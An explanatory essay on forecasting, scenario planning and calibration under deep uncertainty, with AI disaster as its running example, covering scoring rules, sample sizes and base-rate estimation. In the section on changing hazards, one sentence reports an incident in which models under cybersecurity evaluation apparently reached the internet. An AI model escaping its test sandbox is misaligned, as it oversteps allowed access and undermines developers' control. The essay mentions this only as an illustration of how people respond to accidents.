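# Calibrating scenario sets and probabilistic forecasts under deep uncertainty

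## Forecasts, scenarios and the kinds of uncertainty

Planners who face a possible shock, such as a financial collapse, a new pandemic or a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI), can use forecasting or scenario planning. Forecasters give probabilities, which others can later check against events. Scenario planners describe several ways things might go, usually without probabilities, so that an organisation can test its plans against each one. The choice between the two matters most under deep uncertainty, which means that the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how the relevant system works or what probabilities to assign to its inputs.

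The question of whether AI will cause a disaster by 2050 is too vague to settle, so suppose "disaster" means an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least a million people and would not have happened without the actions of an AI system. A point forecast gives a single answer, in this case "no". A probabilistic forecast might give 4% (the figure is only an illustration). Someone who believes the 4% figure also expects no disaster, but may still prepare for one, as homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely. A scenario planner would instead describe several possible worlds. In one, governments might license powerful systems and their use spreads slowly. In another, firms race each other and an automated attack shuts down hospitals and power grids across a continent. In a third, progress stalls because electricity and chips are scarce. The planner would then ask a health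 ministry which of its plans hold up in all three.

On 1 January 2051, the outcome will show whether the point forecast was right, but not whether the 4% probability of disaster was accurate. If no disaster has occurred, that fits 4%, but it also fits 0.1% and, less well, 40%. Judging the figure would require a large number of forecasts by the same person or method. The scenario set is even harder to fault, because its author never stated how likely any of the three worlds was.

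### Basic terms

A *base rate* is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. If a commuter's train was late on 30 of the last 200 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 15%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases treated as comparable, and choosing it takes judgment. On a morning of heavy snow, the commuter would do better to count only snowy mornings, because they resemble today more closely. But there may have been only six of them, which would make the base rate less reliable.

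A poorly chosen reference class can mislead even when records are ample. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines died at a lower rate than the general population of the United States. That population included infants and old people, and the army did not, so the comparison could not be used to judge how healthy the islands were.

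*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could be well calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance every morning, so calibration alone does not make a forecast useful.

A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go, with more detail than a single forecast question. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might imagine that rain starts at noon, the lane floods and half the guests arrive late. A *scenario set* is several such descriptions used together. The couple's set might also include a heatwave with elderly guests and a fine day when the caterer doesn't appear. They can see that a barn with a kitchen would help in every case without assigning any probabilities.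 In a 2003 study for the American research organisation RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes compared a single scenario to a stool with one leg. They wrote that a set usually has three or four scenarios. Some people may think a given scenario very unlikely, but nobody should be able to prove it impossible.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn et al., 2019) gives the example of an energy scenario that specifies the price of electricity year by year. The real price will almost certainly not follow that exact path, and a probability for the path would mean very little.

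### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

People have long disputed whether a probability means anything for an event without precedent. Knight approached the question by asking how well a case can be grouped with others. Throws of a die differ only by chance, so the one in six probability of each face can be calculated. Buildings exposed to fire differ in other ways, but an insurer can sort them into narrower and narrower groups and count how many burn. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works has nothing comparable to count. He estimates the outcome, then estimates how far to trust that estimate. Knight reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group is known, from calculation or statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's, which are too nearly unique to group.

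Knight did not treat the line between risk and uncertainty as absolute. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, and that one can always form a class by accepting a looser idea of similarity. One could count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. He thought another kind of class more important in practice, made up of the same person's decisions in all sorts of situations. People form fairly sound opinions of their own and others' judgment, and they rely on them. A forecasting tournament works on the same principle. Each event may be one of a kind, but a forecaster's judgments form a class with a frequency of success.

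Knight also conceded that the distinction does not affect how someone acts when facing an isolated case. A man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, and has to bet on a draw, must bet as if the chances were even. Few people see their decisions as isolated, because losses on some tend to be offset by gains on others. Knight allowed one exception, the decision on which a person's whole fortune or life depends. A large enough AI disaster would put a whole society in that position, because it would have no later cases in which to recover the loss.

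In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) distinguished subjects by how uncertain they are. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. The most uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for these: "We simply do not know." John Kay and Mervyn King have since used the term "radical uncertainty" for uncertainty that can't be resolved by looking something up or by using a known probability distribution.

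People still have to act, and Keynes described how they do it. They take the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current prices already reflect what is coming, and follow the majority opinion. Beliefs with so little basis can change suddenly and violently. His point about the majority matters for any method that averages opinions, because people who copy one another can agree closely while knowing very little. His list of uncertain matters is more open to question. In February 1937, when he was writing, a well-informed diplomat could surely have given better odds than an ordinary person on a European war within three years, though not on the standing of the wealthy in 1970.

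Lempert, Popper and Bankes took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a 2001 presentation on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and wrote their own definition for policy work that looks thirty years or more ahead. In their RAND study, the term covers situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value different outcomes. Lempert's later, shorter definition keeps the likelihood of alternative futures and the link between actions and consequences, but omits the dispute over values.

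Knight attributed uncertainty to a lack of comparable past cases, and Keynes to the subject being forecast and its distance in time. Lempert and his colleagues attributed it partly to the people who have to decide, and under their definition disagreement among those people is enough to make uncertainty deep. Two flood authorities may each have a century of river records and a full set of probabilities, yet together face deep uncertainty because they use different models of how a warmer climate affects the river. Enough new cases can turn Knight's uncertainty into risk, but another decade of river records may leave the two authorities disagreeing as much as before.

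The RAND study went further than its definition required, claiming that nobody can know how probable the decisive events of the far future are and that even careful questioning of experts does not solve the problem. Knight's manufacturer, who makes such judgments for a living, would find this too strong. Because the claim is partly about accuracy, testing that part requires forecasts that people have checked against outcomes.

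### Scenario planning and scored forecasting

Modern scenario planning began with military questions. Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, was among the first to combine detailed quantitative forecasts with imaginative accounts written as if by people living in the future. According to the RAND study, he reportedly called them "scenarios", a word the nearby Hollywood studios had dropped in favour of "screenplay". Pierre Wack, who worked for the French arm of the oil company Shell, adapted Kahn's approach for business. Shell's planning system then looked six years ahead, and Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of "more of the same". An early French exercise combined two unknowns, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, to give four scenarios. It was little help, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious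 and conflicting strategies.

Wack separated what was uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, floods will reach the cities downstream within days. In the same way, Shell's planners compared Iran's likely oil discoveries with its likely production. They expected its reserves to start falling after about five years, and concluded that Iran would then prefer higher prices to higher output.

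Wack wanted to change how managers thought the world worked, so that they would recognise a shift when it came. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise held that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. Shell's reputation nevertheless rests on its managers' readiness for the 1973 oil crisis, which is close to a prediction. The account comes largely from Wack himself, and without stated probabilities nobody can tell how much of the success was luck. Governments have since adopted scenario planning, including the UK government, which has used it for AI and other subjects.

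Wack argued that forecasts fail when people need them most, at turning points. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Long-range forecasts had done worse. In the 1950s, RAND researchers developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the others'. Of eight specific projections for the year 2000 that one such panel made in 1964, including regional weather control and mining on the Moon, seven failed, by the count in the RAND study. Eight answers from one panel are a small sample. The economists' 2.1% was a point forecast, so its failure does not count against a forecaster who had put a 20% chance on a recession.

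Probability forecasts are scored to find out whether a stated probability, such as 20%, deserves trust. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for weather forecasts that is in essence the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over many forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting and scoring political experts' predictions in the 1980s, and reported in 2005 that on average they were less accurate than simple statistical rules. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which rival teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock's team won. It had selected some of its volunteers for their accuracy and called them superforecasters, and they continued to do well in later rounds. Such tournaments depend on questions with clear answers that are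 known soon, and most of IARPA's questions were resolved within about a year.

### Why AI is hard for both

Some questions about AI suit forecasting tournaments reasonably well. Whether a model will reach a given test score by December resembles many earlier questions, and the record of those helps. The largest outcomes have no such record, and both of Knight's ways of forming a class are hard to apply to them. A forecaster can widen the class to industrial accidents, pandemics or earlier technologies, but her answer then depends heavily on which of these she picks. She can instead appeal to her own forecasting record, but it will mostly cover elections, prices and wars over a few months, and nobody has been able to check whether skill at such forecasts carries over to a disaster decades away.

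Scenario planners can work without precedents, but Wack's method required predetermined elements, such as reserves and production rates in the case of oil. For AI, the nearest equivalents may be the chip factories and power stations already under construction. These determine how much computing will be available more firmly than they determine what the resulting systems will be able to do.

Rapid change makes AI harder to forecast. A forecaster's record on AI soon consists of questions about systems that few people still use. Shell took from 1971 to 1973 to extend scenario planning from a first trial to the whole group, and AI scenarios produced on that timetable could be out of date by the time the board read them. In the early motor industry, nobody knew for years whether cars would have three wheels or four, a steering wheel or a tiller, or engines that ran on petrol, steam or electricity.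 RAND researchers doubt that any panel of experts can reliably pick such winners in advance.

Forecasts about AI also reach the people whose choices will decide the outcome, so they can change it. If a government reads the 4%, tightens its rules, and no disaster follows, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have been right when it was made and helped prevent the disaster. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches no probabilities to its main emissions pathways. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the panel is an intergovernmental body, and governments' responses to the pathways affect how likely each one is. The RAND study warned that interested parties also choose the probabilities that support the policy they already want. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that for such reasons predictions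 can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Whether a single probability for a scenario is useful depends on how much control the user has over the outcome. In the driverless-car scenarios that Wheatcroft and colleagues discuss, a government has a great deal of control if it chooses to regulate, while an insurance company has little. An insurer can sensibly ask how likely it is that AI firms will race each other with few rules. A government that could write the rules would be asking for a forecast of its own behaviour. It would learn more from a separate probability of disaster under each policy it could adopt, although events can test only the forecast for the policy it chooses.

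## How calibration is measured, and how many outcomes it takes

One outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 4% was right, so judging a forecaster requires averaging a score over many questions. Brier noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had disagreed for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts.

### Two scores that reward honesty

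For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry, in units called nats.

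Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score the proof is short. If she believes the chance is q and states p, the score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her choice of p affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For the logarithmic score, stating p instead of q worsens the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is also zero only when p equals q.

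Simpler rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, someone who believed in a 4% chance of disaster would do best by stating 0%. Accuracy, the share of correct calls, does not distinguish a forecast of 4% from one of 0.1%, because both count as "no". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, therefore advise against using accuracy as a main measure.

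### Splitting the score

A Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate what happens from what does not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split them:

Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 10% chance and another 50 a 70% chance. Forty of the 100 events happen, so the base rate is 40%.

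| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.01 (calibration error) | 0.04 (discrimination) |

Base uncertainty is the score anyone would get by always forecasting the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her Brier score is therefore 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21, which matches the average of the 100 separate scores.

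*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the split in two steps. First, within each group of equal forecasts, the average squared error is the variance of the outcomes around the group's frequency plus the squared gap between that frequency and the forecast. Second, the variance within the groups is the variance of all outcomes minus the variance of the group frequencies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that every proper score splits in a similar way, although the logarithmic score measures the gaps differently. In the example, her calibration error is about twice as large in nats in the 10% group as in the 70% group, though both forecasts were off by ten points.

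A forecaster who had answered 40% to all 100 questions would have had no calibration error, but also no discrimination and a worse score of 0.24. In a sharper example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals entering a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. She is less well calibrated, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, but her forecasts are more useful and her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

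Discrimination does not depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who gave 0% to everything that happened and 100% to everything that did not would have the highest possible discrimination. That forecaster would also have the largest possible calibration error. Under the test of usefulness in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), discrimination should exceed calibration error, so that the forecaster beats the base rate.

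Base uncertainty depends on the questions rather than the forecaster's skill, so Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.0475 on events with a 5% base rate and 0.25 on events with a 50% base rate. When seven language models answered the same questions, differences between the questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and differences between the models for 0.5%, according to *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026). Seven models is a small sample, but the imbalance is large enough to make comparisons unreliable unless forecasters answer the same questions.

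### Scoring a set of three scenarios

Both scores extend to a set of scenarios if exactly one of them must come true. The Brier score becomes the sum of the squared gaps between each scenario's weight and its outcome, which is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. With two outcomes, this gives twice the yes-or-no score, so published Brier scores are sometimes on different scales. The logarithmic score is still minus the logarithm of the weight on the scenario that happened.

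Suppose the scenarios are slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and rapid progress happens. Two planners had each given it 30%.

| Planner | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.86 | 1.20 | 0.250 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.86 | 1.20 | 0.425 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores give both planners the same result, even though planner A put most of the remaining probability on the scenario next to the one that occurred. The ranked probability score separates them because it is based on a yes-or-no question at each boundary between scenarios, here whether progress will be slow and whether it will be slow or moderate. Planner A's probabilities for yes are 10% and 70%, planner B's are 60% and 70%, and the correct answer to both questions was no. The last column is the average of the ordinary Brier scores for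 the two questions. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the ranked probability score as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. The average is proper because each Brier score in it is proper.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked score and its sensitivity to distance. It points out that the logarithmic score is "local", meaning it depends only on the probability given to what happened. On that view, the two planners were equally right about the one thing that events could test. The ranked score makes more sense for a user who gains from being nearly right, such as a ministry whose plans for moderate progress would partly work under rapid progress. It also needs scenarios that can be ordered on a single scale. Worlds of licensed, racing and stalled AI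 development differ in their politics as well as their speed, so there is no obvious distance between them.

### Rare events

The choice of score matters most when the events are rare. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. A forecast of 50.9% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount, even though the first forecast understates the danger tenfold and the second would hardly change anyone's plans. Under the logarithmic score, the tenfold error adds about 0.014 nats to the expected loss, nearly ninety times as much as the error near 50%.

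The reason is that each score suits different users. Suppose many users would all lose the same amount in a disaster, and each takes a precaution if the stated probability is above some threshold. The cheaper a user's precaution, the lower the threshold. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss that a forecast causes when the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Fewer than one user in a hundred then has a threshold between 0.1% and 1%, and only those users would act differently on the two forecasts. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%. Anyone deciding whether to pay for insurance against an AI disaster probably has a threshold near 0.

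Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. If an event has a true chance of 10%, the score ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 25%, because 0% is nearer to 10%. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, it ranks 0% above 1 in 400. Jewson thought the zero forecasts were obviously worse, since they ruled out something that does happen. The Brier score is still proper, because an honest forecast of 10% would beat both 0% and 25% in the first example. Jewson's objection concerns how the score ranks two wrong forecasts, and he limited it to users who do not know in advance which decisions they will face. A user who acts only when the forecast exceeds 20% would do better with the 0% forecast in the first example.

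Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. That is fair to someone who claimed certainty, but a single clerical error can trigger the same penalty. Paleka and colleagues show that when question-setters sometimes record the wrong outcome, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by staying further from 0 and 100% than they believe is right. They cite an error rate of 1 to 5% in one set of questions that a search-based system resolved automatically, which is at least as large as the probability in a 1% forecast. For rare AI disasters, the logarithmic score is still the better choice if the organisers forbid forecasts of 0% and people check every recorded event.

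However, a better scoring rule cannot make up for a short record. Suppose 200 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives each of them 1% while a rival gives 0.1%. There is a 13% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rival gets the better Brier and logarithmic scores. There is a 27% chance that exactly one happens, in which case the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score but the rival still gets the better Brier score.

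### How many forecasts it takes

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that a good forecaster can get a worse Brier score than expected on a small sample, because the score depends partly on chance. Measured calibration also depends partly on chance. The number of outcomes needed depends on the size of the error someone wants to detect and how often they will accept a wrong conclusion.

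Suppose a forecaster has given 1% to each of a long series of independent questions, and a sceptic suspects that such events really happen 3% of the time. The sceptic needs about 260 questions to have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the forecasts if the true rate is 1%, and about an 80% chance of rejecting them if it is 3%. With 262 questions, the expected number of events is 2.6 at the lower rate and 7.9 at the higher one. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the chances for a count of independent events, the sceptic meets both targets by rejecting the forecasts if six or more events happen. Cutting the chance of missing a true rate of 3% from 20% to 5%, while keeping the other error at 5%, would take roughly 520 questions.

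More common events need far fewer questions. Under the same limits, 25 questions are enough to tell a true rate of 10% from one of 30%, while telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes more than 2,600. The forecasts that matter most to someone preparing for a catastrophe are therefore the slowest to check, even if all the questions are independent.

When outcomes come one at a time, as in American presidential elections, it can take a long time to tell which forecaster is better. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take for the better of two forecasters to have a 95% chance of having the better record. A forecaster who picks the right winner three times in four would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to outperform one who tosses a coin. If the true chance of a victory is always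 89%, a forecaster who says 89% would need 2,588 years to outperform one who says 85%.

These waits are long partly because the errors are small. Saying 85% instead of 89% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and few users would notice the difference. The tenfold error about a 1% disaster adds even less and takes centuries to detect, but it could decide whether a government prepares.

### Questions that share a cause

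The figure of 260 assumes that knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the others. Few sets of AI questions meet this condition. Whether a model passes a test, whether a company's revenue doubles and whether an automated attack succeeds all depend partly on how fast the underlying systems improve. If progress speeds up, many of the unlikely outcomes can happen together.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of observations. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, then n questions tell them as much about the underlying rate as

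n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a formula that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves for yes-or-no outcomes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and cannot exceed it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to give the number of questions needed, which for the sceptic's test is as follows.

| Correlation between outcomes | Questions needed to match 262 independent ones |
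|---|---|
| 0 | 262 |
| 0.001 | about 355 |
| 0.002 | about 550 |
| 0.003 | about 1,220 |
| 0.004 | no number is enough |

These correlations are small enough that a modest shared cause produces larger ones. Suppose next year has a 20% chance of unusually fast AI progress. Each of the forecaster's unlikely events has a 3% chance in a fast year and a 0.5% chance in an ordinary one. Her forecast of 1% is then exactly right for every question, since 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. The correlation between any two outcomes is about 0.01, so however many questions she answers about that year, they are worth at most about 99 independent ones. If the year turns out fast, a thousand questions will yield around 30 events, and the sceptic will reject forecasts that were correct when she made them. Another thousand questions about the same year would make the sceptic more confident in that mistake.

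Adding periods reduces uncertainty about a forecaster's accuracy that adding questions within a period cannot. Grimmer and colleagues wrote the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy as the sum of two parts. For a given correlation, one part shrinks with every state result, while the other shrinks only with the number of elections. In the AI example, a thousand questions a year carry about as much information as 90 independent ones, so the formula suggests that three unrelated years would be enough. That is optimistic, because the formula accounts only for variance. There is a 51% chance that none of the three years is fast, in which case the forecaster's 1% will look about twice as high as it should be. Years of AI progress are also unlikely to be unrelated, since chips, firms and methods carry over from one to the next.

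Shared causes also distort forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over the two possible election results. One who assumed a particular election winner would have a good chance of finishing first and an equally good chance of doing terribly. With many entrants, the leader is likely to be someone who assumed the correct election result. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

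Organisers can choose questions that are as unrelated as possible. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the main qualities of a good question set. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to change between periods, so that no single election or breakthrough is still unknown to forecasters in every period.

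Testing language models on past questions could avoid the wait for outcomes, because they can answer thousands in an afternoon, but it is hard to keep the answers from them. If a test written in 2025 includes only questions that have already resolved, asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 reveals that she did not, since she would have reached 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such data set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in similar ways. Searches restricted to old pages also returned later information. Even in a large set of past questions from one period, the outcomes share causes, as they do in a set of live questions.

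### What a scenario set can be tested on

Suppose a planner gives slow progress a probability of 20%, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 30%, and rapid progress happens. That outcome would prove the forecast wrong only if the planner had given rapid progress a probability of zero. A second forecaster who had given it 60% would score better, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by two to one. This is weak evidence about which forecaster was better informed, and almost no evidence about how well calibrated either of them is.

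Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define AGI mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI would arrive only once and has not arrived yet, so no forecast of its arrival has resolved.

Calibration can be tested directly if the same people or method produce many scenario sets. Under the sceptic's error limits, it takes about 136 scenarios weighted at 30%, each from an independent set, to tell whether such scenarios come true 30% of the time rather than 40%. Several scenarios from one set cannot replace scenarios from separate sets, because only one scenario in each set can come true, so a team that published one set a year would need more than a century to collect enough outcomes.

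A quicker method is to break the scenarios into component questions that resolve within months. A rapid-progress scenario might imply a certain test score by June, a certain level of spending by December and a certain share of firms using AI agents. Forecasts on these questions can build up a record, though the earlier caveats about shared causes still apply. But good calibration on the components does not show that the probability given to the whole scenario is right. If a forecaster correctly gives 50% to fast technical progress and 50% to weak regulation, the chance of both together could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how the two are related. Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-term ones.

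When a thousand forecasters answer the same question, their answers are all scored against a single outcome, so the correlation between outcomes is 1 and the effective number of observations is 1. The scores can rank the forecasters on that question, or show that one group gave more probability than another to what happened, but the ranking may reflect little more than luck. It becomes informative when the same people have answered many other questions, and most of the evidence then comes from those questions. When no event will settle a question soon, some surveys score forecasters against the opinion of a later panel. These scores measure agreement with the panel, and they show calibration only if the panel is right.

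## Estimating the chance of a shock from few or no past events

Past frequency is a poor guide to the probability of a shock that has happened rarely or never. If an electricity grid has run for ten years without a total blackout, the observed frequency is zero, but a blackout is still possible.

### No events in ten years

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone who had only ever seen the sun rise should be that it will rise tomorrow. Statisticians call his answer the *rule of succession*. Applied to the grid, it treats each year as a trial in which a blackout has the same unknown chance, p. Before looking at the record, the operator regards every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A quiet decade has a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰, so it counts heavily against high values of p. Averaging over all values, each weighted by that probability,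 gives 1/12, or 8.3%, for the next year. After s events in n years, the rule gives

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the frequency the operator would get by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a blackout and one without.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point, with more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It amounts to adding half a blackout and half a quiet year to the record, so the estimate is (s + ½) / (n + 1), or 4.5% for the grid. With 20 blackouts in 100 years, Laplace's rule would give 20.6% and Jeffreys's 20.3%, because the real events would far outnumber the added ones. The choice of rule matters more for the grid, which had no blackouts in ten years, because the numerator comes entirely from the added events. The chance of at least one blackout in the next ten years is 48% under Laplace's rule and 29% under Jeffreys's.

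An operator who does not want to start with a belief about p can calculate how high p could be before ten years without a shock would be surprising. The chance of ten such years falls to 5% when p is 26%, which is the exact 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of years. It gives 30% here and gets closer to the exact bound as the record lengthens. Neither figure is a forecast for next year, because an upper bound is the largest value that fits the record reasonably well, not the most likely one.

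All these figures assume that the chance is the same every year, that one year's outcome does not affect another's, and that someone would have recorded any blackout. The last assumption fails for human extinction. Nobody would be left to record it, so the record would be empty however high the risk.

### Choosing where the record starts

Suppose the grid's control software is three years old. If the grid's engineers think the software changed the risk completely, only those three years count as evidence. If they think it changed little, they can also count many earlier years.

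| Years without an event | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

The same problem arises with the historical record of epidemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. By the list's average estimates, 18 of those that began before 2019 killed at least a million people each. At the end of 2018, someone using Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of another that deadly starting in 2019 could have reached very different answers.

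| Start of record | Years | Epidemics killing a million or more | Estimate for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 BC | 2,446 | 18 | 0.8% |
| 1900 | 119 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 1969 | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |

Covid-19 began that year, but one outcome cannot show which estimate was best. The 1900 start is the easiest to defend, because ancient writers surely missed many epidemics and the only reason to start in 1969 is that the last epidemic on this scale began in 1968. Starting a record just after a disaster makes disasters look rare. Even the count of five depends on hindsight. The list dates the HIV pandemic from 1920, but doctors did not identify the disease until 1981, so a forecaster in 1970 would have left it out.

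The estimate also depends on the reference class. If the operator finds four blackouts among twenty similar grids over ten years, she has 200 grid-years of records, and Laplace's rule gives 2.5% instead of 8.3%. The new estimate is better only if the other grids are in fact similar to hers.

### When the danger is changing

Laplace's rule is unreliable if the future is more dangerous than the past. Statisticians describe a changing danger with a *hazard*, the rate at which events arrive. If the yearly hazards add up to H, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−H). A constant hazard of 1% a year adds up to 0.05 over five years, which gives a chance of about 5%. A hazard that starts at 1% and doubles every year reaches 16% in the fifth year. These hazards add up to 0.31, more than half of it from the final year, which gives a chance of about 27%.

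Ten years without an event do little to show whether the hazard is constant or growing. If the annual chance of an event had been a constant 1%, the chance of ten quiet years was 90%. If it had been doubling every year and would reach 1% only next year, the chance was 99%. The quiet decade is therefore slight evidence for a growing hazard, the more alarming case.

For AI, the hazard is roughly the number of occasions on which a system could do harm, multiplied by the chance of harm on each. The number of occasions grows as firms hand more work to AI agents. The chance of harm on each occasion may rise as systems become more capable, or fall as developers improve their controls. The hazard stays constant only if better controls exactly offset the growth in use, which would be a coincidence. Assuming that the hazard doubles every year is no safer. The doubling could not continue for long, since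 the hazard would pass one event a year in the eighth year.

People also respond to accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the AI company stopped all such tests on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. For AI, a hazard that rises until the first visible accident and then falls is more plausible than either simple curve, although nobody knows how high it would rise. A planner can at least try both curves. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 5%, she doesn't need to decide which curve is right.

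### When a few events do most of the damage

Counting events treats an epidemic that kills a million people like one that kills a hundred million. When sizes vary this much, the average size is also hard to estimate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary America where the average height is still 1.7 metres but heights have a heavy tail. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would meet long runs of tiny ones, and her average would usually be far too low until she measured a giant.

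The epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 4.9 million people on average, but the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounts for 39% of all the deaths, and without it the average would be 3.0 million. Another large epidemic may change the average as much.

Extreme value theory estimates the tail from the largest events alone. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes. The analyst first picks a threshold, u, above which sizes seem to follow a regular pattern. Cirillo and Taleb chose 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. The analyst then fits a standard curve to the events above the threshold, and the chance that an event exceeds a size x is

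(share of events above u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and the tail parameter ξ sets how slowly the chance falls as x grows. If ξ is 1 or more, the theoretical average is infinite, and sample averages never converge. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and β at about 1.17 million.

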